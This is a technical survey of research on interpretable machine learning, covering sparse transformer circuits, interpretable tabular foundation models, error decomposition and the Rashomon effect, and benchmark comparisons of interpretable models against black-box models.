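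Training involves further work that sparsity does not remove. The program must calculate a possible change for every weight, including those at zero, to find out which zeros should become nonzero. The training method also stores running averages for every weight, so memory use depends on the full size of the model.

Some of the cost comes from unfinished engineering. Gao and colleagues experimented with faster code but left much of it out of their training runs so that they could change the design quickly. They see considerable room for improvement, but think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on chips designed for them. Such a chip would need wiring from any place in memory to any multiplier, and that wiring would take up space that a chip for dense models uses for arithmetic.

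### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The code trained models about three times faster in Drori's tests. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

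Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No sensible model of English would predict this. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. A search over thousands of nodes can evidently assemble a circuit for a task that the model doesn't perform.

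Circuits found for real tasks could also misrepresent how the full model works. One task used prompts of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every prompt used to search for circuits had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get the right pronoun from the first name's gender or, as a shortcut, from the opposite of the second name's gender. The shortcut gives the wrong pronoun when both names have the same gender. On those prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it could not have been relying on the shortcut. Yet many of the 77 successful searches, which differed only in their random starting points and data order, found a circuit that used it.

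One cause may be a step near the end of the network that rescales its signals to a standard size. When the search removes most of the nodes, the total signal weakens and this step amplifies what is left, so a few minor nodes can appear sufficient. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to the new prompts for one model but worse for a smaller model.

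Drori used a slightly different search from the original, fixing removed nodes at zero instead of at their average. This gave smaller circuits but, as Drori concedes, perhaps less faithful ones. With averages, the circuit for the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The results are evidence against the method of finding circuits, but they provide little evidence about sparse training itself. They do weaken the 16-fold figure as a measure of interpretability, because it came from a similar search. They affect the bracket experiment less, because the full model made the predicted mistakes.

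### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of circuits. They set a single non-zero weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote 100 short descriptions of those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*", each in the form of a small program.

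To test a description, they restored the weight only at the places it picks out:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Recovery is the share of that increase undone by restoring the weight in part of the text, so it is 0.9 if restoring the weight at the described places lowers the loss to 2.001, and 0.1 if restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009. A description passed if recovery was at least 0.75 at the places it described and at most 0.25 elsewhere, and if it covered no more than half of the text. The final test repeated this on ten new samples of text and required a reliably high average.

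| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share a design and were trained on the same text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the sparse one as having a sparse core and a dense output head, so the layer that turns the final signals into predictions is unconstrained. They say this arrangement loses less capability than making the whole model sparse.

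At least 85% of the non-zero weights in each sparse model lack a reliable description. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the test couldn't capture, because the descriptions mostly refer to a word and its immediate neighbours. For example, a weight that matters anywhere inside quoted text would probably fail. The rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions, varying by up to 30 percentage points in one version of the test, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Descriptions that pass specify only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

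This method replaces a researcher's time with computing. A sparse transformer of this size has tens of thousands of non-zero weights, so writing and testing 100 descriptions of each one would require millions of tests. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used only a sample of the weights.

### Pretrained networks for tables

Some recent networks for tabular data restrict only the final prediction and leave the rest to a pretrained model. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, is a transformer that its developer trains once on a very large number of artificial tables. A user then gives it a table of past cases and new cases, and it predicts the new outcomes without training on the user's data, a method called in-context learning. Its predictions are often very accurate, but the model is a black box.

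Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last part of TabICL with a weighted average of past outcomes. Their version is called KernelICL:

predicted risk = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if past patient i returned to hospital and 0 otherwise, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Past patients whose embeddings are closer to the new patient's get larger weights. If two past patients with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 returned and nobody else did, the predicted risk is 70%.

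On 55 datasets with two possible outcomes, a version of KernelICL was right 82.88% of the time and TabICL 83.05%, a gap that Miftachov and colleagues describe as within 0.2%. By default, TabICL averages 32 predictions made from rearranged copies of the table, and with this averaging it was right 83.33% of the time. The gap is then 0.45 points, which is still small and not statistically significant.

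The weights are less easy to inspect than the formula suggests. Miftachov and colleagues measure how widely they are spread with

perplexity = exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ)

Five equally weighted patients give a perplexity of 5. In the version that scored 82.88%, the perplexity averaged about 29% of the number of past cases. For a hospital with 10,000 records, that is like averaging 2,900 patients, far more than a doctor would check for one prediction. A version using only the five nearest cases was right 81.28% of the time. So on these datasets, predictions that a person could check by hand were about 1.8 percentage points less accurate than a single TabICL prediction, and 2 points less accurate than the default.

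The network does improve the choice of the five cases. On a set of diabetes records, KernelICL with five neighbours was right for 75.3% of patients, compared with 68.8% for ordinary nearest neighbours. Its neighbours were especially close in blood glucose and body mass index, which are known risk factors. The test covered only 154 patients, though, and a doctor looking at a new case would still not know why the embeddings put it near those five.

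Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, give the reader a formula in terms of the columns instead. Their method, TICL³, uses a frozen copy of TabICLv2, a newer version of TabICL, and works in these steps:

1. Get TabICLv2's prediction for every past case, hiding that case's own outcome from it.
2. Fit one linear formula for the whole table that imitates these predictions, with a penalty that keeps it sparse.
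3. For each new case, find the 400 past cases with the most similar embeddings.
4. Fit a second linear formula to the errors that the shared formula makes on those 400 cases.
5. Add the two formulas together and use the sum to predict.

Each column's contribution can be read off the final formula, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. Eisenberg and colleagues compared accuracy on four collections of datasets, using at most 1,600 training rows from each dataset:

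| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | KernelICL | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 84.0% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 86.5% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 80.6% | 77.9% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

Across all 386 evaluations, TICL³ was 1.1 points behind TabICLv2. It did better than EBMs on all four collections, and by almost 4 points on TALENT. The version of KernelICL shown trails by up to 4.6 points, a worse result than in KernelICL's own paper, perhaps partly because the comparison is with a newer black box. A rival team ran the test using its own versions of KernelICL, which it labels "surrogates", so the results don't settle how good the original is.

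The formula in TICL³ explains less than it appears to. On ten of the datasets, the shared formula alone was right 76.1% of the time, and the local correction raised this to 89.9%. The gain comes from a formula that changes with every case and depends on neighbours that the black box chooses. A column with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction by changing which neighbours the method finds. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

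They also tested explanations on artificial data where they knew which columns determined each outcome. They applied LIME, a common post-hoc method that fits a simple formula around one prediction, to TabICLv2. LIME identified those columns slightly better than TICL³ on one task and much better on the other three. An explanation that is part of the prediction accurately describes the last step of the calculation, but it can still be worse than a post-hoc explanation at showing what determines outcomes in the data.

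### Training a network on the user's own table

XNNTab (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025, *XNNTAB*) doesn't use a pretrained model, so users have to train the whole model themselves. The program first trains an ordinary neural network. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the signals in the last hidden layer as a list of features, only some of which are active for any one case. Next, it freezes the autoencoder and the rest of the network and retrains the final layer to predict from the rewritten signals. Because the last two operations are linear, the program can merge them by multiplying their weight matrices, which makes the prediction a linear formula in the new features.

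These features have no names, so a separate program looks for a rule that describes the cases where each one is strongly active. In data on people's incomes, one feature gets the rule "a woman aged 18 or under who works at most 24 hours a week".

Elhadri and colleagues tested XNNTab on seven datasets and scored it by macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally. On a dataset of hand gestures, XNNTab scored 0.634, compared with 0.448 for a decision tree and 0.638 for XGBoost, a standard black-box model made of many trees. On forest types, XNNTab scored 0.878, the decision tree 0.844 and XGBoost 0.942. On credit risk, logistic regression matched XNNTab (0.701 against 0.700) without needing its extra stages.

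Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, but its rules are post-hoc explanations of its features and are often incomplete. The rule about young women covers only 236 of the 978 people for whom the feature it explains is strongly active. The model also uses some features that have no rule. Understanding an average decision means reading about 3 features for spam but 115 for forest types. ProtoGate, which Elhadri and colleagues discuss as an alternative, applies the prototype idea to tables by comparing each new case with typical cases of each class.

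Each new table requires another round of training, including a search for a suitable network design and other settings. An organisation without trained staff would find this harder than fitting an EBM, even if computing were free.

### Whether pretraining moves the cost

For tables, pretraining moves most of the computing from the user to the developer. Miftachov and colleagues had to adapt TabICL to its new final step only once, using 320,000 artificial tables (5,000 batches of 64) and hardware with about 40 GB of graphics memory. A user then needs about 2 seconds per dataset, or about 45 seconds if the program also tunes how quickly the weights fall off with distance. TICL³ needs no adaptation of the pretrained model, and on CC-18 it took an average of 5.5 seconds to prepare for each dataset and 6.8 seconds to predict.

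This answers the argument that harder training excludes people, at least for organisations that can run a pretrained model, though they still depend on that model. A nurse can use a scoring system on paper for years after someone has trained it, whereas every KernelICL or TICL³ prediction requires running the whole network. Nobody can follow the part that the developer trained, so a user who wants to know why two patients count as similar can't find out any more than with the original black box.

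Using concept labels from a captioning model also lowers the user's costs, because the model's developer has already paid for most of the work. An expert still has to check the labels, but this takes less time than writing them.

The developer of a sparse language model can cover the cost of training it, but users must still pay to run it, and a sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to run as a dense one. People who only want to study sparse models can avoid the cost of training them. Gao and colleagues published their models and circuits, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim were able to test existing sparse models without training their own.

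Gao and colleagues have also tried to avoid the cost of running a sparse model by training one alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate each model's signals into the other's. People could then use the dense model at its normal cost and consult the sparse one to understand it. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark, as intended. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. However, the dense model is still a black box, and the sparse model is a post-hoc explanation of it that may be wrong.

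## When a restricted model loses accuracy and when it gains

An interpretability constraint can make a model's predictions worse or better. The best model in H_I cannot beat the best model in H on new cases, but training rarely finds the best model in either set because it relies on a limited number of examples. With few examples, training is more likely to select a poor model from a large set than from a small one, and this can outweigh the disadvantage of the restriction.

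### Approximation error and estimation error

Dziugaite and colleagues split a trained model's error on new cases into two parts:

error on new cases = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the permitted set. Estimation error is the extra error that comes from choosing a model by its results on a finite sample, since the program may pick one that fits chance patterns in that sample. Restricting training to H_I can never lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error, and accuracy improves if the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error rises.

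In an invented example with two hospitals, one small and one large, the best model in H is wrong for 5% of new patients, and the best model in H_I is wrong for 8%.

| Training data | Permitted models | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hospital | H | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| Small hospital | H_I | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Large hospital | H | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Large hospital | H_I | 8% | 0.2% | 8.2% |

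The small hospital gains 4 percentage points of accuracy by using an interpretable model, while the large one loses 2.2. In the usual theory, estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. On that assumption, the large hospital has about 81 times as many records as the small one, and the two sets of models are equally accurate at about 5.4 times the small hospital's number. If the small hospital has 500 records, the interpretable model is the better choice until the hospital has roughly 2,700.

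A common measure of the size of a set of models for this purpose is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way. With ten yes/no features, trees of depth 10 can give each of the 1,024 kinds of patient its own prediction, so their VC dimension is 1,024. Labelling six examples in every possible way would take 64 models, and there are only 40 trees of depth 1, so their VC dimension is at most 5.

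With m training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a model's training error and its error on new cases is, for every model in the set, at most a constant times

√((VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / m)

The estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and true error, because training error may be too low for the chosen model and too high for the best one. If we ignore the δ term, trees of depth 10 need about 200 times as many examples as trees of depth 1 for the same guarantee.

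This is only an upper limit, and the actual estimation error can rise when the set shrinks. Suppose H has three models, which are wrong on 0%, 30% and 40% of new cases, and only the last two are interpretable. Training over H almost always returns the perfect model, which makes no mistakes on the training examples either. Training over H_I will sometimes return the 40% model, because it can happen to make fewer mistakes than the 30% model on a small sample. Here the restriction increases both kinds of error.

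Something similar can happen whenever H contains a nearly perfect model. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the gap may then shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C is a measure of the set's capacity, such as its VC dimension. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, H has a capacity of 10, and H_I has a capacity of 2 and contains no nearly perfect model. Leaving out constants, the limit on the gap is 1% for H and 4.5% for H_I, even though H has five times the capacity. So an interpretability constraint is least likely to improve accuracy on problems that some complicated model can solve almost perfectly.

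### Good models that training misses

So far the program has always found the model with the lowest training error. When it does not, the shortfall is optimisation error, which Dziugaite and colleagues put into a separate formula:

error on new cases = lowest training error in the set + optimisation error + gap between training error and error on new cases

In the earlier example of the two medicines, the best tree with two levels has a training error of zero, but greedy training returns one that is wrong for 40% of patients. The optimisation error is 40 percentage points, and more data would not reduce it. A much smaller failure would be enough to change the result for the small hospital. If its program missed the best-fitting interpretable model and returned one that was 5 points worse on new patients, the total would be 15%, and the hospital would have done better with H at 14%. (Training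 on H can have optimisation error too.)

A designer can reduce approximation error by loosening the constraint, estimation error by collecting more data, and optimisation error by using a better program. Someone who sees only the total error can blame the wrong one. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, made this mistake. In a 2001 paper, Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and concluded that accurate models generally have to be complex. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma. Rudin replies that Breiman had graded CART rather than decision trees in general. CART may have failed to find a better tree, which would be optimisation error. Breiman's other simple models were mostly linear, and their problem was approximation error. A linear formula has to change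 the risk of rearrest by the same amount for every year of age, whereas an additive model can let the risk fall and then level off.

In the largest comparison so far, exact trees were on average less than two points more accurate than CART's trees of the same depth. This only partly supports Rudin, who sees "a world of difference" between CART's trees and optimised ones.

### Many models that are nearly as good

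Breiman also noticed that very different models often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Rudin thinks that this observation undermines his own dilemma. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, developed the argument, which has four steps:

1. On many tables, a large number of models in H come close to the lowest error.
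2. Simple models are spread widely through H, so when the near-best models are numerous, some of them are simple.
3. H_I therefore contains a model that is nearly as accurate as the best in H.
4. So it is worth searching H_I for it.

The Rashomon set makes "come close" precise. It contains every model whose training error is at most θ above the lowest, where θ is a margin that the user picks. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models that belong to it:

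Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of H

If H holds 100,000 models, the best of which is wrong on 20% of the examples, and 1,000 of them are wrong on 21% or less, the ratio for a margin of one percentage point is 1%.

Semenova and colleagues first treat H_I as a random sample from H. If 1% of the models in H are near-best, the chance that 526 random draws miss all of them is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. Once H_I contains a single near-best model, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ε, for n training examples:

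lowest training error in H_I ≤ lowest error on new cases in H + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

Here γ plays the part of θ, but for error on new cases. With 10,000 records, a margin of one point and 99% confidence, the last two terms add up to about 2.5 points. If the best model in H is wrong for 20% of new patients, some interpretable model will have a training error of at most 22.5%. For a set of 100,000 models, Semenova and colleagues calculate how large H_I must be for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability, counting both the luck of the draw and the luck of the training sample:

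| Share of near-best models in H | Models needed in H_I |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,156 |
| 0.5% | 1,051 |
| 1% | 526 |
| 5% | 104 |

Nobody picks interpretable models at random, and the paper calls this set-up artificial. A more realistic theorem replaces the random draw with two conditions:

- Every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ of it.
- Changing a model slightly changes its loss only slightly, by at most K times the distance.

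The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate regions of radius δ that fit inside it. Suppose a good model uses a curve for age that rises steadily from a risk of 0% to 40%. A model with four flat steps can stay within 5 percentage points of this curve everywhere, and one with eight steps can stay within 2.5. If K is 1, replacing the curve with eight steps adds at most 0.025 to the loss. The stepped model is in the Rashomon set if the original model's loss was at least 0.025 below the set's limit.

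### Weak points in the argument

The ratio is hard to measure. Nobody can compute it for new cases. For training data, it is feasible to compute for small trees and linear regression, but otherwise it has to be estimated by sampling. The ratio also depends on whether one counts models or sets of predictions. If a formula includes both age in years and age in days, infinitely many combinations of the two coefficients give the same predictions, so the number of "different" good models means little. Counting sets of predictions avoids this problem.

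Rudin and colleagues describe a rule of thumb that serves as an easier substitute. An analyst runs several very different methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. But this is a correlation, and in the clearest cases the analyst hardly needs the theory. If logistic regression has matched the black boxes, the analyst already has a fairly simple model that predicts well, and the only open question is whether an even simpler one exists.

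A large ratio does not by itself mean that any of the models are accurate, because each model is compared only with the best one in the same set. For example, there are two trees of depth 0, one that always predicts "yes" and one that always predicts "no". If half the patients return, both trees are wrong half the time, so both are in the Rashomon set and the ratio is 100%.

The claim that simple models are spread widely through H can also be false. In the earlier example, where the outcome depends on whether an odd number of ten facts are true, there may be many accurate trees, but no small tree comes close to any of them. The condition about loss fails if loss means the number of mistakes, because a tiny change in a score can turn a right prediction into a wrong one. Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are not easy to verify in practice.

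The theorems give no method for finding a good interpretable model, even if one exists. Finding a short three-group formula, for example, is hard even when one is known to fit perfectly. The paper therefore recommends running the standard methods first and using their results to judge whether a slow, constrained search is likely to succeed. This could save an organisation from a search that would fail, but it doesn't reduce the cost of a search worth running.

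The experiments are more encouraging than these objections suggest. Semenova and colleagues took 38 classification and 14 regression datasets and fitted deeper and deeper trees, or polynomials of higher and higher degree. In all 52, extra complexity at first reduced the training error while the ratio stayed about the same or grew. After a certain point, the error hardly changed and the ratio fell. The complexity at that point was often a good choice for predicting new cases. But each comparison was within one family of models, so the experiments do not show that a small tree can match a neural network.

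### Why noise favours simple models

The argument needs a reason to expect many near-best models in the first place. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, look for it in noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that the columns cannot predict. Whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on whether he finds a job, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. They describe a chain of events:

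1. Noise increases the variance of a model's loss.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between training error and error on new cases.
3. An analyst who checks the model on held-out data notices the gap and switches to a simpler set of models.
4. Near-best models make up a larger share of the simpler set, which may therefore contain a model that is simpler still and predicts well.

Suppose noise reverses each outcome with a probability of 20%. A model that was wrong for 10% of patients is now wrong for 26%, because it keeps 80% of its old mistakes and gains new ones on 20% of the other patients. If e is the error rate, the variance is e(1 − e), which rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The paper limits the gap for near-best models as follows:

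gap ≤ (2/3n) · ln(R/δ) + √((2σ²/n) · ln(R/δ))

R is the number of near-best models, σ² is the largest variance among them, and n is the number of examples. If R and n are both 1,000 and the confidence level is 99%, the limit rises from 5.3 to 7.4 percentage points between these two variances.

To test how analysts react to noise, Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets and let cross-validation choose the depth of CART's trees. The chosen depth fell as the noise increased. They also measured the Rashomon ratio on 14 datasets for trees of one to seven levels. For linear models with one to four features, they used six datasets and a version of the ratio that counts predictions. Both ratios fell as the models became more complex, and for trees they proved this under certain conditions. The total number of trees grows enormously with each level, and most of the additional trees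 are bad.

Noise can increase the number of near-best models even if the analyst changes nothing. In another experiment, Semenova and colleagues reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and listed all the near-best trees of depth 4. On average, the number of these trees rose with the noise. This may be because reversing a share ρ of the outcomes at random multiplies the difference between any two models' expected error rates by 1 − 2ρ, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best. With 20% noise, for example, models that were wrong for 5% and 8% of patients become wrong for 23% and 24.8%, and the difference shrinks from 3 points to 1.8.

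In the same calculation, noise of this kind narrows the gap between the best models in H and H_I but does not close it, so insisting on H_I would still add 1.8 points of approximation error for the large hospital. With limited data, noise also tends to raise estimation error, which can favour the smaller set. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. They have a proof only for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, where adding noise to the features increases the ratio.

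### Tasks with little noise

Rudin concedes in a 2025 essay that the Rashomon effect may be weaker where there is little noise. There is no randomness in whether a photograph contains a chair, so a large enough network can be right nearly every time, and any error that a simpler model adds is a real loss of accuracy. Rudin also accepts that very complex networks dominate image recognition and language. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect that the interpretable networks in the previous section can match ordinary ones without a trade-off.

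For noisy problems she makes a much stronger claim, that complex neural networks have made no progress on many of them "because they can't". One of her examples is Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and replied to Breiman's 2001 paper. His models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well on test data, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception.

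Rudin's claim now looks too strong for tabular data in general. In the comparison of pretrained networks described earlier, TabICLv2 beat EBMs on all four collections of datasets, by between 1.4 and 5.1 points. Some of those datasets may contain little noise, so the result does not refute the theory. But someone with a new dataset can't tell from the theory alone whether a simple model will be accurate enough, and has to try one.

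A restricted model can also improve accuracy by helping people find faults in the data, an effect that the error formulas leave out. From 2007, Rudin's team worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using dispatchers' notes and records of cables going back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power engineers could discuss the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem. Rudin credits this process with making the predictions more accurate overall. Better data would also help a black box, but in this case the team needed a readable model to find the faults.

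### The frontier between accuracy and simplicity

A designer can usually choose how strict a constraint to impose. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, look for the most accurate model at each level of strictness:

minimise error(m) subject to complexity(m) ≤ ℓ

Repeating this for every value of ℓ gives a curve called the accuracy–interpretability frontier. The rise in error along the curve is the accuracy lost to a stricter limit.

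They measure complexity by imagining someone explaining the model in steps. For a linear formula, each step changes one coefficient. Simply counting the steps gives the number of features, but two explanations of the same length can differ in how sensible the formula looks along the way. So the paper also offers a measure that adds up the errors of all the intermediate formulas:

complexity = Σₖ γᵏ × error after step k

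A large γ favours explanations with few steps, and a small γ favours those that become accurate early. (This γ is unrelated to the margin in the Rashomon theorem.)

One example uses average test scores at Californian schools, with ten features per school. The designer already has a formula based only on the share of pupils who qualify for cheaper lunches, and wants to improve it in a way that is easy to explain. With γ set to 1, the method found these steps:

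| Step | Change to the formula | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | lunches only | 0.122 |
| 1 | add average income in the district | 0.122 |
| 2 | reduce the weight on lunches | 0.117 |
| 3 | add the share of pupils learning English | 0.099 |
| 4 | add spending per pupil | 0.097 |

The lowest error any linear formula can reach on this table is 0.095, so the four-feature formula closes about 93% of the gap between the original formula and the best linear one. Adding income does not help at first, but it allows the next step to correct the weight on lunches, which had been a proxy for income.

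Bertsimas and colleagues do not report how well the formulas predict scores at other schools. This matters because the price of interpretability can be negative on new cases, as it was for the small hospital (−4 points). It can never be negative on the data used for fitting, because loosening a constraint cannot increase the lowest error on those data. An organisation that wants to know the price for its own data therefore has to measure the frontier on held-out cases.

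Measuring the accuracy lost at each level of interpretability also requires a program that finds the best model at that level, or some of the apparent loss will be optimisation error. For linear formulas, Bertsimas and colleagues say that standard software can solve the problem exactly with up to about ten features and ten steps. On a table with 100 rows and six features, the exact solution took five seconds, and an approximate method found an equally good answer in 0.02 seconds.

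## How much accuracy interpretable models lose in practice

In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the United States military, invited proposals for explainable AI and included a chart of accuracy against explainability. The chart shows accuracy falling steadily as explainability rises, from deep neural networks to decision trees. Rudin wrote in 2018 that every recent review she knew of assumed a trade-off of this kind.

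She objects that the chart is not based on data. Its axes have no scale, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in explainability. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare CART, a program from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and attribute the difference to interpretability. Removing parts of a complicated model until it predicts badly would produce a falling curve, but an analyst who wanted a simple model would not build one that way.

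The explainability axis also has problems. *Research paper published in IJIM*, a University of Magdeburg notice about a study of how users perceive models, describes three distinct groups of algorithms instead of a continuous curve. It also notes that a model can be mathematically interpretable without being easy for its users to understand.

Measuring the accuracy loss requires a dataset, a good interpretable model and a good black-box model. Most of the disagreement in the literature is about which dataset and models to choose.

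### Rearrest, credit and manholes

Rudin's best-known example compares COMPAS with the short rule list that CORELS found. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about a defendant, while the list's three rules use only age, sex and prior offences. On records from Broward County, the two have similar rates of false alarms and of missed rearrests.

A model that needs three facts may even be more accurate in daily use than one that needs 130, because people make mistakes when they type in the facts. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS scores seem to be common and have sometimes changed bail decisions.

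COMPAS is a weak baseline, though, because experts designed it without any standard machine learning method. An interpretable model that matches its accuracy shows that courts could use something simpler, but not whether a better black box would be more accurate than both. Rudin provides stronger evidence on that question, reporting that standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate at predicting rearrest, for many types of crime and several definitions of rearrest. None was very accurate. For example, the small trees that SPLIT found for the COMPAS data were wrong for about 32% of new cases.

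Credit data gave a similar result. In 2018 FICO, the credit-scoring company, held a public challenge to predict which borrowers would fall behind on their payments and to explain the predictions. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead of explaining a black box. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a simple model of loan default, probably this one, that was just under 1% less accurate than an equivalent black box and that an average bank customer could understand.

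In the New York manhole project described earlier, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. The team gained more accuracy by using readable models to help correct the data. The most accurate models the team found were sparse and used features it had constructed during the project.

Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, despite having worked on many in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. But she advocates interpretable models and chose which cases to describe, and all of them involve noisy outcomes. A fairer estimate of the accuracy lost needs many datasets that were not chosen to argue for interpretable models.

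### Ninety tables and a limit of seven

According to the summary in INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), François Candelon, Theodoros Evgeniou and David Martens tested many models on nearly 100 datasets and found that 70% of the time a more explainable model could be used without losing accuracy. They reported the results in *Harvard Business Review*. INSEAD Knowledge gives the figure as almost 70% of the datasets.

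The study behind these articles, which Evgeniou and Martens carried out with Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp, found nearly the opposite. The best black box beat the best interpretable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%), and the interpretable model did at least as well on the other 28 (31%). The articles could still be right if they count a small loss as no loss, because the gap was small on most of the datasets. However, INSEAD Knowledge mentions no such threshold, and it would be quite a coincidence if applying one gave the same percentage, so someone may have reversed the figure by mistake.

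The 90 datasets, some real and some simulated, were tables with two possible outcomes. The researchers trained models on three quarters of each table and tested them on the rest. They counted a decision tree, a set of rules or a logistic regression as interpretable only if it had at most seven leaves, rules or coefficients, because psychologists estimate people can hold about seven things in mind at once. The black boxes were random forests, which combine the votes of many trees; neural networks with one hidden layer; and support vector machines, which draw a curved boundary between the two outcomes. Trees, rule sets and formulas with more than 50 parts also counted as black boxes.

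The loss in accuracy was small for most tables and very large for a few, and on a few others the interpretable model was much more accurate. An average summarizes such results poorly. If 80 tables had a gap of 1 point and 10 had a gap of 20, the average would be 3.1 points, which is not close to the gap on any table.

A looser limit would probably have reduced the losses, since a limit of seven parts rules out EBMs and most of the trees in the comparisons described earlier. The study may have understated the losses by leaving out boosted trees, which are usually among the most accurate black boxes for tables. However, it chose the best model of each type by its score on the test cases, from up to six black boxes but only three interpretable models per table. This tends to exaggerate the losses, because luck affects every score, and the best of six scores tends to be higher than the best of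 three even if all the models are equally good.

Some of the loss may have come from training rather than from the limit. The researchers also trained small models to imitate the best black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes. This made the small models slightly more accurate on average, mainly on the tables where a black box had been more accurate, possibly because the black box had already smoothed out some of the noise. But the researchers also allowed two extra training methods at this stage, so part of the improvement could come from having more models to choose from. An organisation using this approach has to train a black box first.

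The accuracy gap between black boxes and interpretable models tended to be larger on tables where no linear formula separates the two outcomes well. It tended to be smaller on tables with more irrelevant information, which made both types of model less accurate but affected the black boxes more. This fits the theory that noise favours simple models.

### Additive models against black boxes

Additive models are more serious competitors because their curves can follow patterns that seven coefficients cannot. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tables of data. They used 68,500 training runs to search for good settings, about 245 for each method on each table. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability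 for tabular data.

That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because wins for an additive model on a few datasets are enough to refute a strict trade-off. Someone choosing a model also needs to know how often additive models lose and by how much. *GAM(E) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, compared five additive models with six common methods on 12 datasets. Their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute first describes the additive models' results as "competitive", then makes the stronger claim that the models are "technically equivalent" to black boxes.

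Billa and colleagues regard the work of Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but criticise it for leaving out other interpretable models. Their own benchmark covers 216 datasets but includes no black-box models, so it can't be used to measure how much accuracy the omitted models lose by comparison.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, by Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), reviewed 143 papers that compared the two types of model on a total of 430 datasets. According to Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, the review found that by 2024 there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy, however complex the neural network was.

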